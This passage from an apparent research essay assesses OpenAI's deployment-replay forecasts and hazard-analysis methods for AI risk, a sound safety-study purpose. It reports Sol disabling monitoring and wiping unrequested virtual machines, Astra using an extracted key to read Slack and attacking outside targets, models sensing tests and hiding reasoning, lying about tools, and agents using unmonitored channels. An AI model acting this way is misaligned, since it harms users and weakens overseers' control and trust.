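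One team could test this method by training a model to have several odd habits that appear at different frequencies, then having another team audit the replays without seeing the list of habits. OpenAI could also check the method against real cases. In September 2026 it published *Our framework for reporting model misalignment* with six reports of unexpected or concerning behaviour from the previous six months. For each report, OpenAI could say whether a replay before release had revealed the behaviour and, if not, whether the behaviour was absent from the replies or the audit had overlooked it.

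### How well it predicted rates

The researchers tracked 20 kinds of misbehaviour. Eleven were forms of disallowed content, such as hate or help with violent crime, and the other nine were mostly forms of dishonesty, such as the model claiming to have finished work it had not done. They settled their forecasts for GPT-5.4 before looking at the real rates, although they revised them after the model's release to use a more realistic replay. The forecasts for earlier models were retrospective.

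#### Up or down

The simplest question for a developer is whether a failure will become more or less common. OpenAI had been judging this with "challenging prompts", real messages that had made earlier models misbehave. Challenging prompts and deployment simulation both cover nine kinds of disallowed content across three changes of model, which gives 27 comparisons. In 13 of these, the real rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5. Deployment simulation got the direction right in 12 of the 13 (92%), and challenging prompts in 7 (54%). Across all 20 kinds, deployment simulation got the direction right for 84% of changes this large.

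Nine of the 13 cases were retrospective. Also, three of the six misses by challenging prompts came from a test on which no model had produced any extremist content, so it could not show a change in either direction. Without those three cases, the score is 9 of 10 for replayed conversations and 7 of 10 for challenging prompts, a much less impressive gap. But the three cases also show that a test every model passes can miss a real change. Between GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, extremist content in real use rose from 0.8 to 4.6 per 100,000 replies while the test result stayed at zero.

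#### How often

The typical forecast was off by a factor of 1.5, and across 60 forecasts the correlation between predicted and realised rates was 0.91 on a logarithmic scale. This correlation is less informative than it looks because some failures are a hundred times as common as others in every model, so any forecast that roughly preserves their order will correlate well. For GPT-5.4, the published rates give a correlation of about 0.88 for the simulation and about 0.87 for a forecast that assumes the rates stayed the same as GPT-5.2's.

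The table shows three of the simulation's successes for GPT-5.4 and its two worst failures compared with assuming no change. The figures are incidents per 100,000 replies.

| Misbehaviour | GPT-5.2, real | GPT-5.4, predicted | GPT-5.4, real |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Asking for needless confirmation | 45.0 | 22.6 | 17.6 |
| Help with violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
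| Fabricating facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

Williams and colleagues had predicted that the simulation would beat the assumption of no change, but its average score was no better, although it was more accurate for 11 of the 20 kinds of failure. It was more accurate for 8 of the 11 kinds whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5, but for only 3 of the other 9. A developer can't tell in advance which group a failure will fall into, and a forecast of a large change isn't a reliable sign. The simulation predicted that calculator hacking would almost disappear, but its rate tripled, so the forecast was 21 times too low.

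The simulation estimated rates better than challenging prompts did for 6 of 9 kinds of disallowed content. After seeing the results, the researchers found two mistakes in the rival forecasts, and correcting each one made their own method look worse. They reported the corrected figures, which makes the remaining results easier to trust.

#### Where the errors come from

To find the source of the errors, the researchers had GPT-5.4 replay its own real conversations. The ratio of the forecast to the real rate then splits into two factors:

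*r*_c(X→Y) / *r*_c(X) = [*r*_c(X→Y) / *r*_c(X→X)] × [*r*_c(X→X) / *r*_c(X)]

The first factor compares X on Y's conversations with X on its own conversations, so it reflects changes in what users bring. The second compares a replay of X's conversations with the original conversations, so it reflects flaws in the replay. Most of the largest errors came from the second factor. With a perfect replay, the worst error would have been about 2.5-fold instead of 21-fold. The researchers suspect the main cause was that the replay software generated replies differently from the software serving real users, and have since fixed this.

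OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), a safety report on a model released that July, gives some evidence of progress. When GPT-5.5 replayed its own conversations, the typical error was a factor of 1.2 for disallowed content and 1.5 for misaligned behaviour. But OpenAI could not fairly check its earlier forecasts for GPT-5.5, because it had changed the replay process too much. If this happens with every release, the method will keep improving without building a track record. OpenAI could avoid this by running the old process alongside the new one for one more release.

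The forecasts for GPT-5.6 Sol, the largest model in that family, included a 40% rise in disallowed sexual content, from 0.05% to 0.07% of replies. OpenAI judged that the model still met its safety standard. OpenAI used a lenient test for deciding which changes were real. The test allowed a 10% chance of a false alarm for each kind of misbehaviour, with no adjustment for testing many kinds, so testing 20 kinds would produce up to two false alarms on average.

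### Whether models can tell a replay from real use

A model that recognises a test may behave better than it would with real users, or more carelessly if it thinks nothing is at stake. OpenAI says this awareness has already influenced the results of some alignment tests. Williams and colleagues measured it for GPT-5.2 in three ways. They asked a separate copy of the model whether each transcript came from a test. They also had monitors search the model's written reasoning, first for statements that it was being tested for alignment, and second for any thoughts about how somebody would grade or monitor it.

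| Measure | Real conversations | Traditional tests |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A separate copy classifies the transcript as a test | 5.38% | 98.9–100% |
| The reasoning mentions an alignment test | 0.018% | 1.2–26.8% (alignment tests only) |
| The reasoning considers grading or monitoring | 0.12% | 0.84–76.0% |

The copy classified 5.1% of the replayed conversations as tests, almost the same share as for real conversations. On the other two measures, the replays were within a factor of 2.6 of real use. Traditional tests were usually recognizable by their format, such as an exam-style question or a request for a file called "solution.py". Most of the real conversations that the copy wrongly flagged as tests involved users who were trying out the model's abilities or wanted help with schoolwork.

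In this experiment, GPT-5.2 continued its own past conversations with users. In an actual forecast, an older model wrote the earlier replies, and the new model could plausibly notice that they don't sound like its own.

Later results for coding agents are less reassuring. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that Astra's reasoning showed awareness of a test in 9.6% of replayed tasks, compared with 2.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol on the same tasks and 0.76% in the original traffic. The 0.76% isn't an exact baseline, because several models had produced that traffic. Astra still had about 57% fewer severe incidents than Sol when OpenAI counted only tasks in which neither model voiced suspicion. However, the system card also reports that Astra is better than Sol at controlling what appears in its written reasoning, so the remaining tasks may include some in which Astra suspected a test but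 didn't voice it.

### Replaying the work of agents

Replaying a conversation is fairly easy when the model only has to answer. A coding agent may use hundreds of tools in one task, and many of them change files or send requests to other computers. Giving an unreleased model the real tools could cause the harm that the simulation is meant to predict. Williams and colleagues therefore had another language model make up the tools' responses, and gave it four aids:

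- the original conversation, so that the same request gets the same answer, including any errors the first agent ran into
- a copy of the code as it stood at the time, in which the simulator can run commands
- a database of past requests to tools and the responses to them
- permission to read from network services but not to change anything

The researchers tested the simulator on coding tasks from a set of about 120,000 that OpenAI employees had given to agents. A judge model saw the real and simulated continuations of the same task and had to pick the real one. It wrongly picked the simulated one 11.6% of the time when the simulator had no aids and 49.5% of the time when it had all four, close to the 50% expected if the judge could not tell them apart. The researchers had spent eight rounds improving the simulator and the judge in turn, so 49.5% is close to the best case. In later tests,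 a newer judge picked the simulated continuation 42% of the time for GPT-5.6 Sol and 42.6% for Astra. The original conversation is also less helpful when a new agent takes a very different route from the old one, as a more capable agent often might.

#### A forecast about severe misbehaviour

Before releasing GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI replayed employees' coding tasks with both Sol and GPT-5.5. Sol did things that a reasonable user would not expect and would strongly object to, such as disabling a monitoring system, more often than GPT-5.5 did. When OpenAI monitored employees' real use of Sol, it saw an increase of similar size. In one real case, an employee asked Sol to delete three virtual machines. Sol couldn't find them where it looked, so it wiped three others without asking, possibly destroying unsaved work.

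This is the best evidence so far that developers can use replay to foresee problems with agents, because the forecast concerned serious misbehaviour and real use confirmed it. But OpenAI took some of the replayed tasks from employees' use of an early version of Sol, so part of what it was forecasting had already begun.

#### Comparing two models on the same tasks

To test Astra, OpenAI replayed 54,218 tasks with both Astra and Sol. A monitor flagged severe misbehaviour 34 times for Astra and 73 times for Sol, a difference too large to put down to chance. Astra was flagged more often than Sol for searching for passwords and other credentials, even though it had fewer flags in total. In one replay, Astra was investigating duplicate notifications when it extracted a secret key from a running service and used it to read Slack messages.

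Many things changed between Sol and Astra, so the comparison can't show which change helped. To test a single remedy, a developer could replay the tasks using one model, with and without an instruction never to use credentials it had not been given, and compare the number of flags. That would be far cheaper than repeating a crisis exercise with officials, and the situations would be identical both times.

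### Replay outside OpenAI

Outsiders can't access a company's private conversations, so Williams and colleagues tested what outsiders could do with public ones. They replayed 100,000 conversations from WildChat, which volunteers contributed in 2023 and 2024 in return for free use of ChatGPT. Predictions from these conversations were off by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for OpenAI's own recent data. The predictions were also right about which of two models would show less of a given kind of misbehaviour 63.9% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Outsiders usually can't see a model's full reasoning either. Hiding it from the grader increased the average error for misaligned behaviour from 2.5-fold to 3.1-fold, although this difference could be due to chance.

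WildChat also did well on the one known discovery, calculator hacking. *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* (Sheahan and Carroll, 2026) reports that GPT-5.1 showed this behavior in these old public conversations at about the same rate as in real use. An outside researcher could therefore have found it without OpenAI's data, at least once the model was available. The data are much weaker for failures involving tools and long tasks, where errors were about 37 times larger. About two thirds of the sampled conversations contained no more than two user messages, and 3% were only a greeting.

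Sheahan and Carroll then ran 10,000 WildChat prompts through 15 models from four developers and had an OpenAI model judge whether each reply was misaligned in any way. Eleven of the models also had published scores from Petri, Anthropic's tool for automated audits, and ranking them by those scores gave almost the same order as ranking them by the WildChat results (rank correlation 0.97). This is surprising, because Petri tests for serious misconduct in invented situations and WildChat is mostly everyday chat. Sheahan and Carroll are unsure whether everyday failures are a good guide to serious ones or Petri's overall score mostly reflects everyday failures too. If the second explanation is right, neither ranking would be much help in judging the dangers that matter most.

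No other developer appears to have published forecasts of this kind and checked them after release. The nearest work is at Nubank, a Latin American digital bank that tests its customer-service agents in simulated conversations before customers use them. The bank's paper, *Screen Before You Serve* (2026), reports that batches of 100 simulated conversations took less than ten minutes and exposed failed tool requests and a faulty server setup. Tools that would change a customer's account return invented responses, so the screening can't show what happens in the bank's systems after an agent acts. Nubank uses the simulations to decide which versions to put through a live trial and doesn't treat them as an accurate copy of real use. The results support the general idea of screening by simulation, but they don't test whether OpenAI's forecasts would work elsewhere. Testing that would require another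 company to publish predicted rates before a release and real rates afterwards.

### Rare failures

Consider a catastrophic failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations. By the formula for repeated runs, the chance that it appears at least once in a replay of 1 million is

1 − (1 − 1/10,000,000)^1,000,000 ≈ 9.5%

If a model fails in one of every 10 million conversations, a developer would need to replay about 30 million conversations for a 95% chance of seeing the failure at least once. If auditors need ten examples to notice a pattern, the same chance requires about 157 million. Yet a service with 50 million conversations a day would produce this failure about five times a day. OpenAI puts the practical limit of its experiments at failures that occur in about 1 in 200,000 messages.

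Williams and colleagues suggest replaying more of the conversations where failure is more likely, then correcting for the skewed sample. Suppose an agent fails only when a user asks it to clear out old files. One conversation in 1,000 contains such a request, and the agent fails in one of every 10,000 of those. Replaying 1 million such conversations would produce about 100 failures, and multiplying the failure rate in that sample by 1/1,000 gives the overall rate of one in 10 million.

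This works well for measuring a danger that somebody already suspects. To find an unsuspected one, the developer needs a more general way to tell which conversations are likely to contain failures. OpenAI has found that conversations in which the user's mood worsens are about twice as likely to contain violations of its Model Spec. If the rare failure followed the same pattern, replaying only those conversations would raise the chance of seeing it from 9.5% to about 18%. OpenAI has also built a tool called LASER, which combines simple classifiers with reasoning models to pick out the conversations most worth examining. To make a one-in-10-million failure easy to find, such tools would have to select conversations in which it is far more than twice as likely as usual.

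### Failures that need a new ability or a new use

Replaying more old conversations doesn't help if the situation has never occurred. In the notation used earlier, P(*s*) is zero in the old conversations, so the replay will contain no example of *s* and can't show what the new model would do in it. For example, people don't ask a model to run a project for a week if it loses track after an hour. They will once a new model can do it, but the old conversations don't show how a model behaves days into a project. OpenAI ran into this problem with the long-running model whose internal use it paused, and concluded that a test should match real use in both the kind of task and its length.

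Replaying conversations can also miss threats that arise when agents interact, as the attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 shows. Before releasing GPT-5.6 Sol that month, OpenAI audited simulated ChatGPT conversations with the model and found no new class of misbehaviour. Sol was one of the two models involved in the attack, which depended on more than a thousand agents passing messages to one another. A replay includes only one model answering one user. The simulation of coding tasks gave a relevant warning by predicting that Sol would exceed its instructions more often, but it did not indicate that agents would organise.

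Constructed tests can include situations that don't come up in replay. The UK AI Security Institute put Astra in a simulated cybersecurity challenge where earlier attempts had failed and internet access seemed to have been left on by accident. In 60 of 499 runs (12%), Astra took malicious actions against targets outside the challenge. When the instructions ruled out internet access more explicitly, it did so in 2 of 500. In the replay of employees' coding tasks, the monitor had flagged severe misbehaviour by Astra in only 0.063% of cases. The two results are compatible because such situations rarely arise in employees' work. The institute does not yet know how far Astra's actions depended on its suspicion that the challenge was simulated.

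A developer can narrow the gap by first giving the new model to a small group, collecting the conversations that its new abilities prompt, and replaying them with later versions before a wider release. OpenAI partly did this when it replayed tasks from employees' use of an early version of Sol. The first group would still meet any new failure without warning, so the developer would have to limit what the model can do for them and watch its actions closely. The developer could also ask people in various jobs to write the requests they would make if the model had the new ability, and add those to the replay. These requests could give the audit situations that no past conversation contains, though they would not show how often people will make each request.

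## How simulation compares with hazard analysis, expert panels and written scenarios

Asking people to write the requests they would make of a more capable model is partway between simulation and older methods in which analysts imagine the situations themselves. These older methods don't require players, conversation logs or a working model.

The methods are easier to compare using one example. A company's model passes its safety tests because the tests check for flagrant misconduct and the model commits none. It then gains influence by persuading its users, including the company's own staff. Thomas Kwa's games have already produced this threat, so anyone who now applies another method to it knows the answer in advance, and every method will look better than it would in a blind trial.

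### Working backwards from a disaster

An analyst draws a fault tree by starting with one unwanted event and working back to its causes, joining them with AND if all are necessary and with OR if any one is enough. The tree shows the minimal cut sets, which are the smallest combinations of causes that produce the event. An event tree runs forward from one initiating event through the success or failure of each safeguard. Touzet and colleagues recommend using cut sets to decide which pathways to quantify first.

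In the example, the unwanted event is that the model gains lasting influence over the company's decisions. For this to happen, the model must pass the tests, users must follow its advice, and nobody must notice the pattern. The model can pass either because no test measures persuasion or because it recognises tests and behaves differently in them. There are therefore two minimal cut sets, and both include the failure to notice the pattern. A new test for persuasion would block only one, while a reliable record of which decisions the model had changed would block both.

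The tree can also yield a probability. With invented values of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.4 for the three conditions, and assuming that they are independent,

0.6 × 0.3 × 0.4 = 0.072

But the people who should notice also use the model. If persuading users also raises the chance that nobody notices to 0.9, the result is 0.162, more than twice as high. Touzet and colleagues observe that published attempts to quantify risk tend to overlook such dependencies. A fault tree can include a dependency that the analyst has thought of, but it can't easily represent a loop, such as persuaded staff rewriting the tests that the next model must pass.

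A bow-tie diagram puts the unwanted event in the middle, its causes on the left and its consequences on the right, with safeguards drawn on the lines between them. For the persuasion example, it would probably show many safeguards on the left, such as tests before release, and very few on the right, because a company has no obvious way to undo influence. The diagram is useful for finding such gaps, but the analyst has to identify the unwanted event first.

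Koessler and Schuett (2023), in *Risk assessment at AGI companies*, similarly argue that bow ties often make knowledge explicit without adding any. They found more than 100 techniques in finance, aviation, nuclear power and biological laboratories, and selected ten for companies that aim to build artificial general intelligence. They did not include fault trees as a separate technique because reducing a catastrophe to yes-or-no events in a straight causal chain may be too simple.

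| Rating | Techniques |
| --- | --- |
| Strongly recommended | Risk taxonomies; the Delphi technique; risk matrices, which rank risks by likelihood and consequence |
| Recommended | Scenario analysis; bow ties; causal maps; fishbone diagrams, which sort the causes of one risk into categories |
| Encouraged | System-theoretic process analysis; checklists; cross-impact analysis, in which experts estimate how each event would change the likelihood of others |

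These ratings are Koessler and Schuett's judgement, not the result of a trial, and they take account of effort. For example, Koessler and Schuett advise companies to start with bow ties and save system-theoretic process analysis for complex problems, because it takes so long to learn and apply. Of the ten techniques, they class only scenario analysis, fishbone diagrams and taxonomies as ways to identify risks. The other seven mostly help people understand or rank risks already on a list.

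### Accidents in which nothing breaks

System-theoretic process analysis, or STPA, treats safety as a problem of control. Leveson and Thomas developed it for complex systems, especially those that contain software. It has four steps:

1. The analysts list the losses they want to prevent and the hazardous states that could lead to them.
2. They draw the control structure, which shows who gives instructions to whom and what information comes back.
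3. They go through each instruction and work out when it would be unsafe to give it, to withhold it, to give it too early or too late, or to stop it too soon.
4. They look for reasons why each of these might happen.

The method can uncover accidents that a search for broken parts would miss. Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues (2025) note in *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* that a loss can occur even when every component of a control loop works properly.

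*Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues, 2026) applies STPA and two related methods to a coding agent that works inside a generic AI company. The company's safeguards, reconstructed from public documents, include monitoring of the agent's work, human review of its code and limits on what it can access.

Researchers applied STECA, a hazard analysis method, by treating AI companies' published safety policies as a plan and looking for missing responsibilities. They found about 50 gaps. For instance, the policies name someone who can expand a model's deployment but nobody who can cut it back. The policies also don't specify who keeps the access rules up to date or who reports incidents.

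An analysis using STPA showed that an order to stop the agent could arrive too late because the warning waited in a queue or because the company's decision procedure was slow. OpenAI had reported a delay of 30 minutes before review. At an assumed, modest rate of one action every ten seconds, an agent would take 180 actions in that time.

The third method, FRAM, traces how ordinary variation in people's work can add up to harm. It led to four patterns:

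- Safeguards drift in the same direction, because staff loosen all of them under the same pressure to get work done.
- A new model arrives overnight, while the monitoring is still set up for the old one.
- Code written by the agent gradually becomes the standard by which reviewers judge the agent's later code.
- Reviewers read the agent's explanation before or alongside its code, and end up confirming the explanation instead of checking the code.

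The last pattern is a small version of the persuasion example. The agent influences its reviewer, possibly without intending to, and does so without lying or breaking a rule. Carlucci and colleagues derived this on paper, without observing a game or a model.

Events in the summer of 2026 provide a rough check on the analysis by Carlucci and colleagues. At the UK AI Security Institute, monitoring detected agents' attacks on outsiders only after the agents had acted, which resembles the late order to stop in their analysis. This counts in favour of STPA, though delay is a fairly obvious weakness. But they also assumed that the system's design limits how copies of a model can communicate, although an Anthropic report among their sources acknowledged that models "will discover unmonitored channels". In July, about 1,200 of OpenAI's agents found such channels. Analysts who include a safeguard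 in the control structure may stop questioning whether it exists.

The analysis has other limits, most of which Carlucci and colleagues acknowledge. They worked from descriptions of how companies are supposed to operate, and a missing name in a public document doesn't mean nobody has the job. Other analysts would probably have drawn the system differently and found different hazards. A language model suggested many of the candidate scenarios. The researchers assigned no likelihoods and did not confirm that any of the patterns occurs in a real company, but they threw out two patterns, one because the assumed safeguards made it unrealistic and one because it was ordinary software maintenance.

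STECA, by contrast, starts from the written plans. A role-playing game may suggest that nobody has the authority to withdraw a model, but somebody still has to check the plans to confirm it.

For the persuasion example, an analyst using STPA would draw the safety team as a controller of the model and ask where the team's information comes from. If much of it comes from colleagues whom the model advises, the team may fail to restrict the model when it most needs to. A possible remedy is to give the team a source of information that the model can't influence. The analysis wouldn't show how persuasive the model is. Carlucci and colleagues also set the boundary of their system at the edge of the company, so an analysis like theirs would leave out officials and voters. FRAM has a further gap because it assumes that nobody is deliberately working against the safeguards.

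In the first step of STPA, someone also has to decide that influence counts as a loss. Rismani, Dobbe and Moon point out in *From Silos to Systems* (2024) that engineers have traditionally used STPA where people agree on what is unsafe, such as a plane that could crash. People who followed a model's advice and liked the results may not agree that anything went wrong.

### Asking a panel of experts

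The Delphi technique combines experts' judgements without letting the most senior or the loudest dominate. The organisers send each expert the same questions. The experts answer separately and give their reasons, which the organisers share anonymously with the whole group. The experts then revise their answers, usually over two to four rounds, until they agree or stop changing their minds.

The evidence for Delphi is about estimation. According to Koessler and Schuett, Delphi is usually more accurate than averaging separate judgements or unstructured discussion, at least for near-term forecasts and quantities with a known answer. They found only one study of its long-term accuracy, a 30-year forecast about the mental health profession in the United States. The panel correctly judged whether 14 of 18 scenarios would happen. Coin tosses would do at least that well only about 1.5% of the time,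 but forecasters could beat a coin just by knowing whether most such changes happen.

The organisers of that study wrote the 18 scenarios, so the study did not test whether a panel can find a threat that nobody has listed. Organisers can ask an open question in the first round, but unusual answers may be lost in later rounds. If one expert in twenty suggests that a model could gain power through good advice, the other nineteen can talk that expert out of it, or the organisers can drop it from their summary. RAND's analysts kept the remark about compromised telecommunications that only one group had made. A Delphi organiser who is looking for overlooked threats should likewise save the first-round answers and treat consensus as a separate result.

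For the persuasion example, a panel could estimate how likely it is that a model will soon persuade people better than a skilled human can. The facilitators of Kwa's games had to assume an answer. Experts have a poor record of predicting unprecedented events, so the estimate would be weak, but the panel would at least give reasons and a range of opinion.

### Categories, and what companies do with them

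A risk taxonomy sorts known risks into categories, and its gaps can point to new risks. Researchers at Google DeepMind made a grid of ways an AI accident could become an existential catastrophe. One axis is the technical source of the problem, which can be a flawed objective, poor generalisation from training, or both. The other is the route to catastrophe, which is either a single power-seeking AI or several interacting systems. The researchers placed published threat models in the six cells, but two of the cells for interacting systems contained only question marks.

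An existing classification of global catastrophes mentioned AI only as a weapon. Koessler and Schuett filled this gap by combining its categories differently to describe a collapse of the food supply after it had come to depend entirely on AI systems that people trusted too much. This took them one sentence, which shows how little work the method requires once the categories exist. Most of the effort goes into creating the categories, and DeepMind's taxonomy of risks from language models had 23 authors.

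For the persuasion example, a taxonomy would supply a heading such as "harmful manipulation". This would prompt people to think about the subject but leave open whom the model persuades and what it gains. A company could test only for political propaganda and consider the category covered.

AI companies now rely heavily on risk categories such as cyberattacks and biological weapons. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, researchers at SaferAI, an AI risk management organisation, scored the published policies of 12 companies. Most policies cover two to four categories, and only Google DeepMind's covers all four that the researchers suggest, including harmful manipulation. The median score for identifying risks was 16%, and no company scored above 10% for committing to look for new kinds of risk. Only Meta and xAI stood out for publishing concrete threat scenarios or causal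 pathways, and no company published the probability or severity of its scenarios.

The benchmark is demanding and comes from SaferAI's own proposals. It covers only written commitments, in versions that companies have partly replaced. A company may do more than it promises. For example, OpenAI searches replayed conversations for kinds of misbehaviour that are not on its list. But if a company hasn't promised to continue a practice, it can stop without telling anyone.

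Some AI companies leave out risks for reasons that would exclude most overlooked threats. OpenAI and Meta publish criteria for the risks they track, including that a risk be measurable and its harm instantaneous or irremediable. Slowly growing influence is hard to measure and not instantaneous, so it would qualify only if someone had already shown it to be irreversible. Cohere excludes risks from autonomous AI partly because research on them often lacks clear threat models. If companies wait for a clear threat model before they look for a danger, someone else has to find it first.

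The supply of threat models outside the companies is also uneven. Touzet and colleagues found that public risk scenarios tend to focus on a single area, such as cyberattacks or biological threats, and seldom trace the whole chain from hazard to harm.

### Combining the values of key variables

In morphological analysis, analysts choose a few important variables, list the values each can take, and consider every combination. This forces them to look at combinations they would not otherwise have thought of.

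The Centre for Future Generations, a European think tank, used this method to write scenarios about advanced AI. Its staff began with 25 variables and cut them to nine that were as independent of one another as possible. Each was a yes-or-no question, such as whether AI agents at least triple the speed of AI research or whether one developer is a year ahead of the rest. This gave 512 combinations. The staff discarded those that seemed inconsistent, implausible or irrelevant, and grouped the others into about ten stories. *The future of AI* presents these as five scenarios with two endings each, arranged by how fast AI improves and how many actors control it.

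This method is most likely to miss a surprising future when staff discard combinations. The staff ruled out an escalating race between the United States and China unless AI had greatly accelerated AI research, which removes 128 of the 512 combinations, or a quarter. But governments can start a race because they expect a breakthrough, even before it happens. The staff also left out futures in which powerful AI models are freely available and nobody misuses them on a large scale, because these seemed less useful to policymakers, not because they were unlikely. Both decisions are reasonable for producing a short set of scenarios for busy readers. Anyone searching for overlooked threats would do better to keep the rejected combinations and ask someone else to argue for a sample of them.

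Twenty outside experts commented on the drafts, in a process partly modelled on Delphi. Their comments changed at least one story. The staff had assumed an arms race would lead to acute conflict, but some experts thought a long, tense stand-off was also possible, so the published scenario has both endings. Reviewers can reject an assumption that players would inherit from the scenario they are given. In the animal movement's exercise, by comparison, the organisers noticed that all their games drifted towards war.

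The nine variables include persuasion only as a form of misuse, in which people use AI to sway an election. Analysts would need different variables to find the persuasion example. They might ask whom the model persuades (the public, the company's staff or officials), what it gains (access, money or a say in its own rules) and why nobody objects (no test exists, each step is permitted, or the reviewers rely on its advice). Three options for each variable give 27 combinations. In one, the model persuades staff, gains a say in its own rules, and is reviewed by people who rely on its advice. This closely matches what happened in Kwa's games, and the exercise takes an afternoon. However, the grid doesn't show the order of events, and it leaves out any variable the analysts don't list.

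GO-Science, the British government's science office, used a similar approach in *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026). It combined six major uncertainties into five scenarios and left out any response by the British government so that officials could test their own policies against each scenario.

### Writing the story down

A detailed written scenario is the method most similar to a role-playing game, because its writers also have to decide what each actor does next. The main difference is that in the scenario, the same few people decide for every actor.

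The best-known written scenario is AI Futures Project's *AI 2027*, in which AI surpasses people at all tasks during 2027. The team aimed to predict accurately, not to recommend anything. They wrote the scenario one period at a time until they reached an ending, then discarded that draft and started again. They drew on about 25 tabletop exercises and comments from more than 100 people. The first ending they completed was a race that goes badly, and they later added a more hopeful branch from roughly the same starting point.

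The project's later scenario, *AI 2040*, assumes instead that superintelligence is further off and that the American and Chinese governments cooperate to delay it. It describes what the team thinks governments should do, so it can't be used as a second forecast to check the first. The Centre for Future Generations' scenarios aren't fully independent of *AI 2027* either, since two of its authors were among the twenty experts who commented on them.

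Scenarios that give dates have a clear advantage over most games because readers can check them later. Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, wrote an earlier scenario in 2021 that anticipated controls on chip exports and training runs costing $100 million. The *AI 2027* team says the earlier scenario also got many things wrong. A list of successes is hard to interpret without the full list of predictions, but anyone can go back to the 2021 text and count the hits and misses. Readers can also check the Centre for Future Generations' "Plateau" scenario, in which AI progress has flattened by late 2026, and see that it has not.

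#### Scenario scrutiny

AI Futures Project's *Scenario Scrutiny for AI Policy* proposes using stories to test plans. Anyone who recommends a policy should write a plausible scenario in which it makes the world better, repeatedly asking what happens next and whether each actor is still following its own interests. According to the post, this can expose six weaknesses:

- The proposal is only an appeal to good values, such as "democratic" AI development, with no detail behind it.
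- It relies on a bad analogy. Retraining workers helped in earlier waves of automation, but may not if AI can also do the new jobs.
- Nobody has thought about the consequences of success, for example what a country would do after winning a race to build advanced AI.
- Somebody in the plan acts against their own interests for no reason.
- Parts of the plan contradict each other or the author's own predictions.
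- The policy does not affect the main problem. A law that makes AI companies pay for harm may not matter once a company has to choose between losing control of its AI and losing a race.

The team's own experience is the best evidence for the method. While writing a scenario in which the United States and China agree to pause, they realised that a robust agreement would need technology for checking compliance, much of which did not exist. They added an earlier crash programme to develop it, and the realisation also changed their policy priorities.

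In the persuasion example, a writer might scrutinize a proposal that every model must pass a persuasion test before release. In the story, the test measures whether the model can change a stranger's mind in one conversation, and the model passes. Staff then consult it every day for six months. When the test is due for revision, they ask the model for advice, and the advice is good. The writer now has to explain who would object. This exposes a gap in the proposal and suggests keeping the model out of decisions about its own tests. It doesn't show how often real staff would follow such advice, and it may miss routes to influence that don't fit the plot.

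#### Whether vivid stories mislead

The most serious charge against written scenarios is that they persuade for the wrong reason. A good story can make an event seem likely just by making it easy to imagine, as playing through a scenario can. Yet each added detail makes the whole story less likely. If a scenario has ten steps and each has an 80% chance of following from the one before, the chance that all ten happen is

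0.8¹⁰ ≈ 11%

A reader who finds every step convincing can easily come away thinking that the whole story is probable.

The AI Futures Project concedes most of these weaknesses of written scenarios. It warns that writers may fixate on one scenario, overestimate its likelihood, and feel more confident about parts they have skipped over. It also says that a story doesn't show which details matter or how sure the writers are of each. Its answer is to write many scenarios with different starting conditions, add notes about uncertainty, and ask outsiders to look for parts that are still confused. It argues that abstract arguments hide more confusion than stories do.

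That last reply is plausible, but the post doesn't test it. One outside reader listed strategies missing from *AI 2027* that had never come up in the project's exercises, which is some evidence that outside readers are useful. A researcher could easily test the main criticism by asking one group for the probability of a takeover before and after they read a scenario, and a second group before and after they read the same argument as a list of claims. If only the first group's estimates rose, the story would be persuading people in a way the argument alone did not.

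The Centre for Future Generations considered assigning likelihoods to its scenarios but decided not to, so that policymakers would think about each one. Readers will probably form their own estimates anyway and favour the most vivid ending. *Scenario planning for AI x-risk*, a forum post, gives a better reason for leaving out probabilities. It argues that neither AI expertise nor forecasting yields reliable predictions in this field, so strategists should look for plans that hold up across several futures. That reason applies only when strategists test a plan against several scenarios.

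Another objection is that actors do not always follow their interests. One reader of the post replied that leaders also act from pride or on a whim, citing President Trump's tariffs. The project lets writers include such behaviour if they explain it. A game deals with this more naturally, because a player can take offence without planning to.

### The methods side by side

Simulations would handle the persuasion example differently from any of these methods. A role-playing game has already produced it, including a sequence of events, but the participants decided how persuasive the AI was. Kwa's games suggest an experiment with a real model in a constructed environment. This would show whether the model tends to persuade users like this, but simulated users are poor evidence of whether real people would be persuaded. A replay of past conversations covers only the model's next reply, so it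 could catch a manipulative answer but would miss influence that builds over months.

In the table, E marks entries based on evidence, meaning at least one test, count or documented case. A marks entries based on argument or expert judgement.

| Method | New threats | Coverage | Cost | Repeatability | Probabilities |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Fault trees and bow ties | Few (A) | Causes of one chosen event; people underrate missing branches (E) | Low (A) | Fair (A) | Yes, if the inputs are known (A) |
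| STPA and related methods | Gaps in responsibilities and feedback (E) | One system, within a chosen boundary (E) | High (A) | Analysts would differ (A) | No (A) |
| Delphi | Few after the first round (A) | The questions asked (A) | Days to months (A) | Fair, with a new panel (A) | Yes; good for near-term questions (E) |
| Taxonomies | Empty categories (E) | Broad, never provably complete (A) | High to create, low to reuse (E) | Authors would differ (A) | No (A) |
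| Morphological analysis | Odd combinations, if nobody discards them (A) | Every combination of the chosen variables (A) | Low for a grid (A); eight months for full scenarios (E) | High for the grid, low for the filtering (A) | No (A) |
| Written scenarios | Missing steps in a plan (E) | One path per story (A) | High for *AI 2027* (E); low for a single page (A) | Low (A) | Poor for a whole story (A) |
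| Role-playing games | Reactions between actors (E) | What players try and facilitators allow (E) | Hours of many people's time (E) | High with a script, low without (A) | No (A) |
| Constructed environments | New forms of known failures (E) | Situations that somebody or some model invents (E) | Minutes of work per idea with automated tools (E) | High (E) | Only within the chosen situation (E) |
| Replay | One new habit so far (E) | Past uses of a model (E) | Low for a company with the data (A) | High (E) | Yes, for common failures (E) |

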